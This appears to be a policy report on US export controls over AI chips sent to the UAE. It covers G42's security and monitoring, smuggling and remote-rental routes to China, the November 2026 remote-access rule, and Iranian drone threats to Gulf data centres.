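Confidential computing worsens this trade-off. It keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside the protected part of the chip, so even the operator can't read it. The chip can prove that it is running approved software, but not what the customer intends to do with it. Alvarez & Marsal, which sells this kind of verification and generally thinks it works, says that checking end use is only "partially solved". It adds that AI agents make this harder, because one agent can call other programs and agents in long chains.

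### Staff and networks

Semafor also reports that G42 screens staff, customers and visitors, and doesn't allow Chinese nationals to work in its data centres. Screening can reveal a criminal record, large debts or past work for a Chinese military supplier, but it can't reliably predict who will later take a bribe. The ban is simple to apply, though an intelligence service can recruit people of any nationality.

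Contractors are a particular security problem. Lawfare describes shared data centres in which short-term local technicians routinely swap servers and could get past keycards and cameras. There, an American company's servers may stand inches from those of a Chinese tenant. A building in Abu Dhabi used only by OpenAI would avoid the risk from other tenants, but it would still need technicians with access to the servers.

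G42 keeps its computing systems on a physically separate network from cameras and cooling equipment, so a hacker who breaks into a camera can't move from there to the servers. This separation would not stop an intruder who came in through a customer's legitimate connection or a corrupted software update.

Removing Huawei equipment also reduced the risk of hidden access built into the hardware. A G42 representative told CSIS for its paper *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Another representative admitted that much of it had already lost considerable value. Microsoft officials said their staff had seen the equipment being taken out.

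### Protecting model weights

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network. Semafor calls G42's encryption "military-level" because it meets FIPS 140-2, but that is a general US government standard for encryption modules, and a newer version replaced it in 2019. More importantly, the protection depends on who holds the keys. If G42's administrators can obtain them, encryption would still keep someone who steals a disk from reading OpenAI's weights, but it wouldn't stop the administrators.

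Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre also helps protect models from theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up one terabyte. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in a little over two hours. A cap of 10 megabits per second would lengthen this to nine days, giving the operator a better chance of noticing. The cap need not disrupt a text service much, since a million answers of 500 words come to only about 3 gigabytes, but a video service would need far more.

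Limits of this kind do not stop distillation, in which a user copies a model's abilities by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. To detect it, the model's owner has to look for suspicious patterns in the questions. Alvarez & Marsal list protecting weights, including against distillation, as an unsolved problem.

### The 2024 template for foreign data centres

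BIS already had a written model for approving foreign sites, its validated end-user programme, which lets approved buyers receive controlled goods without separate licences. It extended the programme to data centres in 2024. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State had to approve each operator. Operators had to commit to extensive physical and network security, accept on-site reviews and report to BIS, and their governments might also have to give assurances. BIS revised the programme in January 2025 as part of its wider changes to chip controls (BIS, 2025).

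The 2024 programme and the July 2026 list for the UAE both replace individual licences with advance approval. Under the 2024 rule, approval applied to named sites and came with security duties, whereas the 2026 list names companies and leaves the address column blank. The Federal Register text mentions neither the RTE nor the common operating picture. In its February plan, G42 voluntarily offers several measures that BIS required in 2024, such as monitoring and access for regulators.

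The voluntary version could be better than the 2024 programme in one respect, because a working common operating picture would provide information every day, whereas the programme relied on reports and visits. BIS could combine the two approaches by making the common operating picture a condition of G42's next approval.

### How secure a site with frontier models should be

The best-known benchmark for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a site should be able to stop.

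| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and a few days |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million and several months |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | $10 million and a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations | Up to $1 billion and several years |

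The right security level depends on the model. If a site runs only open-weight models, nobody needs to steal the weights, and security matters mainly for customers' data. An older closed model might need SL3. A leading American model is an obvious target for Chinese intelligence, so a site that holds one needs at least SL4, and SL5 if theft of the model could change the military balance. American sites don't meet SL5 either, and RAND judged in 2024 that it was not yet achievable and would require help from national security agencies.

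Neither G42 nor OpenAI appears to have published a security level for the campus. The closest outside evidence is the CSIS visit to a G42 and Microsoft data centre in late 2024. Company representatives told the visitors that the centre's controls matched typical American commercial standards, and the visitors found nothing to contradict this. CSIS left open whether such controls would be enough to stop state attackers. Ordinary commercial security probably corresponds to SL2 or parts of SL3. The visit was not a technical audit. It also took place before construction of the campus began, so the new buildings may be better protected.

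*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that new AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers and that those outside the West will be especially vulnerable. It adds that security is easier and cheaper to build in at the start. This is a reason to set a standard for Abu Dhabi soon, since 4.8 of the planned five gigawatts are still unbuilt. Until one is in place, OpenAI could limit the risk by keeping its newest models in the US and serving customers only older ones from Abu Dhabi, though this would make the site less attractive to customers.

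### Who checks G42?

Helberg defends the monitoring by arguing that G42 has volunteered for more scrutiny than American rules require. MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that he called the system "unprecedented" and said it could spread across Pax Silica if the trial succeeded. He also said that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" whenever Washington raised concerns about China. He is right that the offer goes unusually far, since few large companies would let a foreign government continuously monitor how customers use their computers.

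Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 owns the framework and can therefore shape the standard to help it buy more chips, rather than to keep chips from adversaries. But operators normally design their own controls because they know their systems best, and BIS could still reject a weak design. The objection is stronger for testing, because if G42 chooses what to record, stores the records and decides which ones count as alerts, American officials will see only what G42's system was built to detect.

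The consultants' evidence is inconclusive. Alvarez & Marsal say that the framework has already produced leading AI models, and name Jais 2, an Arabic language model, and Med42, a medical one. But both came out before G42 announced the framework, Jais 2 in December 2025 and Med42 in October 2023. The firm also recommends a permanent role for independent security consultants. It openly discloses that it would gain from this, since it already does such work at KAUST with the Commerce Department's approval. The recommendation is still sensible if the consultant who tests a system did not help design it and the operator can't easily dismiss a consultant who finds faults.

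Helberg's promise of total transparency was also limited to clusters "used and owned by G42". That wording may exclude Stargate UAE, where G42 probably owns the chips but OpenAI uses them, and it clearly excludes Microsoft's chips in the UAE.

BIS has until G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 to find out how well the system works. Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a large operator starting from nothing needs 12 to 36 months to set up full verification. G42 had the RTE to build on, so it might be ready in time. American officials could test the system by setting up a front company with hidden Chinese owners, trying to rent a few hundred chips and seeing whether G42 notices. They could also remove a server without warning and time how long the alert takes to reach Washington.

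## How chips, computing time or models could still reach China

G42's monitoring, even if it works well, covers only the chips in G42's own clusters. A Chinese company can also buy smuggled American chips, order them through a foreign subsidiary, rent time on them in a third country, or obtain the models that American developers trained on them. The public evidence on smuggling and rental comes mostly from South-East Asia. The evidence from the UAE mainly concerns G42's past work with Chinese companies and what American intelligence agencies reportedly concluded from it.

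### Smuggled and resold chips

Smuggling usually starts with a sale that looks legal. The buyer, a company in a country that can receive the chips, orders servers and names a local data centre as the final user. Once the servers arrive, the buyer ships them to a second country under a false description, and a trader there moves them into China. Nvidia sells mostly through server makers and distributors, so it may never deal with the company that placed the order. Senator Cotton (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department that illicit chips had become common enough in China to support a repair trade.

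Two American cases from 2025 show how chips can be smuggled. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors say others in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, partly by using a company registered as an estate agent.

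Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they misled server suppliers about the final users in deals worth about $390 million (Fortune, 2025). The servers went from the US to Singapore and then to Malaysia, but the Singaporean government did not know where they ended up, according to a later Fortune (2025) story. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue at the time, while shipments to Singapore accounted for only 1 or 2 per cent. The gap mainly shows where multinational companies pay their bills, though critics sometimes cite it as a sign of smuggling.

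By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). They include a co-founder of Supermicro, a large American server maker. Fortune reported in April 2026 that the co-founder's arrest on charges of smuggling $2.5 billion of chips led the company to open an internal inquiry.

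The rule against all this is the ordinary licence requirement. It depends on exporters knowing their customers and on BIS inspecting enough of them.

### The Megaspeed inquiries

The largest case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. According to Thairath Online, it grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company that sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands firm controlled by Megaspeed's founder. On paper, the sale removed the Chinese parent. That mattered later in 2023, when BIS began requiring licences for chips going to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

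According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed bought servers from Aivres, the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. It then allegedly sent them to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia run by its own subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Sending the chips on to China without a licence would have been illegal, but US rules at the time allowed Chinese customers to use chips in those data centres over a network, so the case depends largely on where the chips are.

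According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Cotton's letter links the end of Megaspeed's orders to a crackdown by Malaysia and Singapore that summer, but Nvidia's refusal to sell is a simpler explanation.

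The physical evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Cotton cites a press investigation in which American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) recounts that in 2026 Indonesian officials, acting on an FBI request, raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks without their processors. The empty racks do not show where the chips had gone. Malaysia is checking its customs records for re-exports.

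Singaporean police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role and are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Press reports have alleged that she spied for China, which Beijing denies and Reuters could not verify.

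On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, with conspiring to send Nvidia servers to China, according to *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China* (Shalev, 2026). Shao also owns a business that supplies components for China's missiles and radars. According to the indictment, he paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, including a conglomerate with links to the Chinese armed forces. The Jerusalem Post's *US accuses Chinese businessman of diverting Nvidia chips to China via Megaspeed* puts the scheme at $2.5 billion. No court has tested the charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The day before the charges, Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026) summarised press reports on the company's contracts, which did not show that the hardware reached China.

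The sums in circulation measure different things.

| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $2 billion | Nvidia chips that Megaspeed was thought to have bought, in early reports | Tom's Hardware |
| $2.5 billion | The scheme in the December 2026 indictment | The Jerusalem Post |
| At least $4.6 billion | Chips imported into Malaysia and Indonesia up to November 2025, from customs data | Thairath Online |
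| Over $7.5 billion | Shipments allegedly passed to Chinese firms through subsidiaries | Ang |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts for Nvidia hardware | Kagi News |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count many chips twice. The indictment and the Supermicro case are both valued at $2.5 billion, but nobody has publicly established that they concern the same servers. The customs figure is the most reliable because it comes from import records, though it shows only that the chips arrived in Malaysia and Indonesia. It covers about 136,000 chips, more than half of them from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If half were Blackwells and the rest were H100s, they would have the computing power of about 240,000 H100s, nearly as much as the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi.

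### How many chips reach China

Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. The range is wide because they worked from reported deals and assumptions about unreported trade. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people in the trade, and concluded that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. At $40,000 each, $1 billion would buy 25,000 chips, equivalent to 100,000 a year. Black-market prices are higher, so the same sum would buy fewer.

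The two estimates are roughly compatible, but neither is precise enough to show whether smuggling is growing. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) uses Chinese purchasing records to report on purchases by institutions that the US has blacklisted. Such records can prove that chips arrived, but they usually cover public institutions and show little about purchases by private companies, which are likely to be much larger.

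A total of 140,000 chips would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2025. They would matter much more to China, since Huawei's large data centre at Horinger has an estimated computing power equal to 81,000 H100s.

Washington has also opened a legal route. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Sellers may ship China and Macau at most half as much of a product as they ship to American customers, and the Chinese recipient must screen remote users, according to the Federal Register. The change gives buyers less reason to smuggle H200s, but it does not cover the faster Blackwell chips.

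None of the smuggling cases described here involves a data centre in the UAE. The country's reputation for transshipment comes largely from other goods, especially those sent to Iran and Russia. Small traders in Dubai could use the same methods as those in Singapore, but a five-gigawatt campus with American tenants and inspectors differs greatly from a rented office in Kuala Lumpur. The South-East Asian cases are therefore better evidence of the risk from other Emirati buyers than from the campus.

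### Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

A Chinese company with a subsidiary abroad may be able to use advanced chips without smuggling them. The subsidiary orders servers from a local supplier, installs them in a local data centre and lets engineers in China use them remotely. The chips never enter China, and every company involved may use its real name.

BIS has required a licence for such sales since November 2023. The requirement covers any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer operates. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 ended a year of confusion over whether the requirement still applied.

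BIS lets "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they already have, but Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define the term. An operator that bought its chips through a Chinese parent during the year of confusion cannot be sure it qualifies. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners and to consider disclosing past violations voluntarily.

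There is no good estimate of how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in that year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the number is unclear. Quartz (2026) reports that the concern was Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia. BIS could find out how many chips were sold by asking Nvidia, AMD and the main server makers for sales by customer, as it did with Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed.

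The confusion should not have affected the UAE. According to the guidance, exporters had asked about Chinese-owned companies in places where advanced chips could be sent without a licence before the AI Diffusion Rule. Sending them to the UAE had required a licence since 2023, whoever the buyer was. A Chinese subsidiary in Dubai that received advanced chips without a licence in 2025 would have broken a rule that BIS had enforced throughout.

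The bigger weakness is the ownership test. Megaspeed's history shows how selling a subsidiary to an offshore company can remove its Chinese parent from the records. An exporter would have to find out who really controls the buyer, where its money comes from and who uses its servers.

### Renting chips in another country

Remote rental requires no Chinese ownership. An independent operator buys the chips and signs a contract with a Chinese customer, whose engineers log in from Beijing, upload their data and download the finished model. US export controls did not prevent this until November 2026.

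The best-documented example is in Malaysia. AInauten's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* relays a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200s that a Singapore company, Aolani Cloud, would buy and run in Malaysia. The project would cost more than $2.5 billion. The chips would have the computing power of about 90,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger, one of the largest AI sites in China. If the report is accurate, one lawful contract would have provided all of that computing power, which suggests that rental has mattered at least as much as smuggling.

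### The interim final rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule regulates chips according to what the data centre will do with them, and does not treat renting out access to them as an export in itself.

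Under the BIS text, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, "wherever located", that gives a significant volume of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by not asking questions. BIS will review applications case by case.

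The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS used in the AI Diffusion Rule. That is about 760 H100s, or three to four racks of Nvidia's GB300s. A customer running 760 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations, but could use the same chips for smaller jobs, such as adapting existing models or serving many users.

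Morrison Foerster explains two provisions that make the limit harder to avoid. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's job among linked buildings. Also, if a data centre's chips were imported for local customers and it later offers Chinese customers more than the permitted amount, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if that company took no part in the import.

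Operators therefore have to know who their customers are, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, and track how much computing power each can use. They should probably add up the computing power available to all their Chinese customers, because BIS refers to access for "an entity" while Morrison Foerster's summary uses "companies". Operators that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so ByteDance could use the exemption for TikTok's video feed but not for training a chatbot.

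Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the text, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

#### Why BIS chose five countries

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says only that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Megaspeed operated in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, and the Florida case involved Thailand, but none of the cases described here passed through Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

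The exemption for American-owned companies in the five countries depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Ang quotes Thailand's vice minister for commerce as saying her country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely.

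#### What the rule means in the UAE

Companies in the UAE already needed a licence unless BIS had approved them, so the country's absence from the group of five does not show that BIS considers it safer. The part of the rule on Chinese customers applies everywhere, including Abu Dhabi, and being on the list of approved entities does not exempt a company from it.

The table assumes that each data centre has no other Chinese customers and no linked sites.

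| Case in the UAE | Does the Chinese connection create a licence requirement? |
|---|---|
| Core42 rents 100 GB300s to a Chinese carmaker | No, this is below the limit |
| Core42 rents 1,000 GB300s to the same carmaker | Yes, although BIS has approved Core42 |
| A Chinese online shop rents 1,000 GB300s only to recommend products | No, recommendation systems are exempt |
| A Chinese cloud company's data centre in Dubai buys 100 GB300s | Yes, under the 2023 rule, which has no minimum amount |

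The November rule partly addresses Just Security's objection to the UAE's new status, which was that chips bought under the July rule would escape the limits G42's 2025 licence places on remote use by Chinese customers. Large rentals to these customers now need a licence again, but small ones are still allowed without one unless G42's own policies or agreements forbid them. G42 could close this gap by publicly promising to refuse all Chinese companies, whatever the size of the rental.

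The same document leaves some doubt about whether exporting the most powerful chips to the UAE still requires a licence. In July BIS based that requirement on the worldwide provision in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it has now deleted. BIS says the new requirements come "in addition to" current ones, so it presumably means to keep this one. A short clarification would help, because an exporter could otherwise argue that G42's approval, and its expiry in April, no longer mattered for GB300s.

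### The Remote Access Security Act

The legal basis for controlling the rental of computing time could be stronger. BIS had long held that the EAR did not cover cloud computing, so its new rule controls the chips instead. That gives BIS leverage over any data-centre operator that wants more chips, but much less over one that already has enough.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export control law so that the Commerce Department could regulate remote access directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It does not appear to have become law by early December. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The November rule may make the bill seem less urgent to some senators, but a future administration could withdraw a rule much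 more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

### Models and know-how

A Chinese company that obtains a finished model avoids the expense of training it. A hacker or an employee can copy the weights, a customer can imitate the model by training another on its outputs (distillation), and an engineer can take design knowledge to a new employer. Stolen weights do not wear out as chips do, although newer models eventually surpass them.

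The strongest public evidence is for imitation. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but also the best view of its own accounts. The clearest case involving know-how is that of a former Google engineer. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. Neither case involved the UAE or South-East Asia. The accounts reached Claude over the internet, and the engineer had his access in California.

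The Abu Dhabi campus would do little to make models easier to imitate, since anyone with an account can send questions to a model wherever it runs. It would add more to the risk of theft, because each new site with a copy of the weights is another target for intruders and gives more staff access to the model.

The November rule loosened export rules on models by removing the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so OpenAI needs no licence under that provision to install its best model in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026, and trade-secret law still covers theft. But no general export rule now sets a security standard for weights sent abroad, so the level of security depends largely on OpenAI and its contracts.

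### The allegations about G42

G42 used to buy Huawei equipment, which it says it has since scrapped. In 2020 it opened a large Covid-19 testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi with BGI, a Chinese genetics company. BIS has put several BGI companies on its Entity List, partly because of the risk that genetic data could help Chinese surveillance. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive American goods.

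The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the CIA and other American agencies had issued classified warnings about G42. According to people who had seen or heard of the warnings, the agencies feared that the company could pass American technology to China and that its projects with Chinese companies could give Beijing the genetic data of millions of people. No agency has published evidence that G42 passed on the data.

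In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 related companies on the Entity List. G42 denied having links to the Chinese government or its military industry. The department did not list the company, and two administrations then supported chip sales and Microsoft's investment. They evidently judged the risk manageable, but outsiders cannot infer from this what they thought of each allegation.

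G42 said it had sold all its Chinese investments, but Bloomberg reported that the fund holding them had been taken over by Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm also linked to G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. If so, G42's claim was true, but Sheikh Tahnoon may still have an interest in the success of Chinese technology companies that want access to chips in Abu Dhabi. A minority stake in such a company does not by itself give it that access.

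The most serious allegation is that technology from G42 reached the Chinese military through Huawei and helped it extend the range of air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported that American agencies had obtained intelligence to this effect during the Biden administration. Its sources were anonymous people describing secret intelligence, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable that intelligence was. The report also does not establish that the technology was American or that G42 knew how the military would use it.

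Under Secretary Helberg testified in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties to China. This does not contradict this intelligence report, because he was describing the company's current position and the intelligence concerned its conduct some years earlier. G42 could have helped Huawei and since ended its dealings with it.

If the missile report is correct, it describes a transfer of technology through a business partner, not a diversion of Nvidia chips, so an inventory or a location check would not detect it. BIS would learn more from a list of G42's current research partners, its terms for sharing software with them, and any staff it shares with Chinese companies in Lunate's portfolio.

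## Data centres within range of war

Export controls can't protect data centres from drone attacks. The US and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Within days Iranian drones had damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and in April Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. The war also helped the UAE get chips. When the Commerce Department eased export controls in July, it cited Emirati support in the war as a reason.

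### What it takes to stop a data centre

An attacker can shut down a data centre without damaging its chips, because the site also needs electricity, cooling, cables and staff. Losing any one of them can make it useless.

If the grid fails, batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Generators supplying 200 megawatts, the capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus's first phase, would burn roughly 50,000 litres of fuel an hour. That would require more than 30 large tanker deliveries a day, which would be hard to sustain in wartime. A large transformer can take over a year to replace.

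A rack drawing 130 kilowatts has to shut down within minutes if its coolant stops flowing, because nearly all the electricity that enters a server becomes heat. Much of the cooling equipment is outdoors, where blast fragments can hit it. If network cables were cut, the chips would keep running but customers couldn't use them. A site may also close because engineers can't travel to it safely.

Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi represent about $7.6 billion. Analysts commonly put the price of an Iranian Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* argues that cheap drones let Iran keep up pressure while saving its better missiles for selected targets. A single drone could idle a whole building by hitting the substation, though it would not destroy the whole building.

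### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March "objects" hit a data centre in the UAE run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and caused a fire. About 60 AWS services went down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS then confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that another drone had damaged infrastructure near a site in Bahrain. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

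Much of the damage was indirect. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes how customers lost banking, payment, ride-sharing and food-delivery services.

Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain sites again later in March, although AWS did not confirm direct damage that time, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). Cruise missiles struck Bahrain months later, and Iranian state media claimed the missiles had "destroyed" the data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

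| AWS location | Position in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bahrain | AWS cannot restore data stored only there |
| UAE, the zone hit first on 1 March | AWS cannot restore data stored only there |
| UAE, the other two zones | Repairs continuing, with no completion date |

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power supplies. Customers often copy their data between zones to protect it from a fire or power cut. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out the limits of this method when an attack damages several zones at once. AWS said in Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) that most customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS has not said how many customers lost data permanently.

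A strike on an AI campus would not necessarily erase its most valuable data, the model weights, because copies would normally exist elsewhere. Its computing capacity would be harder to replace. A bank's database needs only a few servers in another country, but the work of 100,000 GB300 processors can move only if someone has a similar number of chips to spare.

### Iran's threats against Stargate UAE

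On 3 April Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) released a video showing the Stargate site and threatened "complete and utter annihilation" if the US attacked Iranian power plants. According to TechSpot's *Iran threatens OpenAI-backed Stargate AI data center*, the threat covered energy and communications facilities belonging to Israel and to companies with American shareholders. The IRGC had also named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", including G42, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026).

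The video included a map showing the site near Al Dhafra air base. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that two people confirmed the location to Reuters and that it was not public at the time. Iran attacked the base during the war. The base's air defences may help protect the site, but the site is also close to one of Iran's main targets.

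Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argues that the threat was credible because the IRGC had already attacked commercial data centres. The threat was also conditional, and seems intended to deter American strikes on the Iranian grid. A ceasefire followed within days. No public report describes an attack on the Stargate site, where the first two buildings are now complete.

### Investors, tenants and insurance

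The clearest sign of hesitation is that OpenAI still had not signed a lease in September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Tom's Hardware relays. Both governments had presented OpenAI as the campus's first tenant, eventually taking a fifth of the capacity. RT en Español's *OpenAI suspende proyecto de servidores de IA* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, says that OpenAI suspended the project because of the attacks, but the Journal's report that the deal appears stalled does not establish that. A dispute over price, or over who pays for the chips, could also delay a lease, and OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress". If the Journal is right, G42 has finished two buildings without a binding commitment from their main user.

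Other companies have continued with their plans. State-backed Emirati firms kept building the campus after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the war, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The newspaper also reports that Saudi Arabia's Humain plans to raise an initial $2.5 billion and still intends to build more than six gigawatts of capacity. AWS says it is working to replace the damaged infrastructure. In September, AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* said that American technology companies were still exploring computing capacity abroad and that the Gulf states were competing to host it.

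Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran wanted to create hesitation about Emirati AI projects but failed. Construction in Abu Dhabi supports this view, but the missing lease counts against it. Announcements are weaker evidence than contracts because companies that have already invested in the Gulf have good reason to sound confident.

Even investors who stay may want a higher return. MEPEI's *Navigating AI in the Gulf* reports that the American envoy Steve Witkoff said the Gulf now carries a "risk premium" because of the threat to its data centres. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so owners need separate cover or must bear the risk themselves. There appear to be no public prices for covering a Gulf data centre, but a fairly modest premium of 1 per cent a year on the first phase would cost $76 million. Cheap power is one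 of the Gulf's main attractions, and each cent saved per kilowatt-hour is worth about $17.5 million a year at 200 megawatts. By this rough calculation, the premium would cancel out the savings from electricity that was 4 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than elsewhere.

### What it would cost to spread the campus out

The UAE is revising its plans. Reuters' sources said in September that the first phase would continue on the original site with some added protection, while the rest of the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and extra back-up power and cooling. They might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review". Reuters could not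 establish how the changes would affect costs or completion dates.

With five equal sites, losing one would remove a fifth of the capacity instead of all of it. But keeping all five gigawatts running after that loss would require 1.25 gigawatts of spare capacity, which would cost about $47 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE. Operators would probably accept reduced service instead.

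Each extra site also needs its own substation, fibre routes, guards and technicians. If spreading and hardening the remaining 4.8 gigawatts added 20 per cent to the cost of everything except the chips, the extra cost would be roughly $17 billion, or 9 to 10 per cent of the total. The 20 per cent is an assumption, and tunnels could cost much more.

Splitting the campus into separate sites would make it harder to train a leading model, but the sites could answer customers' questions almost as well as one large site. An attacker would need more weapons to hit ten sites than one, but the defender would need interceptors at all ten. American officials would also have more places to inspect.

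Building underground would protect servers better than it would protect cooling equipment, which still has to release heat into the outside air. The UAE's mountains are in the north and north-east, and Ras Al Khaimah, in the north, is closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. The whole country is within range of Iranian missiles and drones, so spreading data centres across it can limit the damage from one strike but not from a long campaign. For a customer that mainly needs continuous service, reserve capacity outside the Gulf would be safer than a second Emirati site.

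### The war and the chip negotiations

The UAE had sought easier access to chips for years. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the war began. They pointed to India, which won better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner of the US in 2016.

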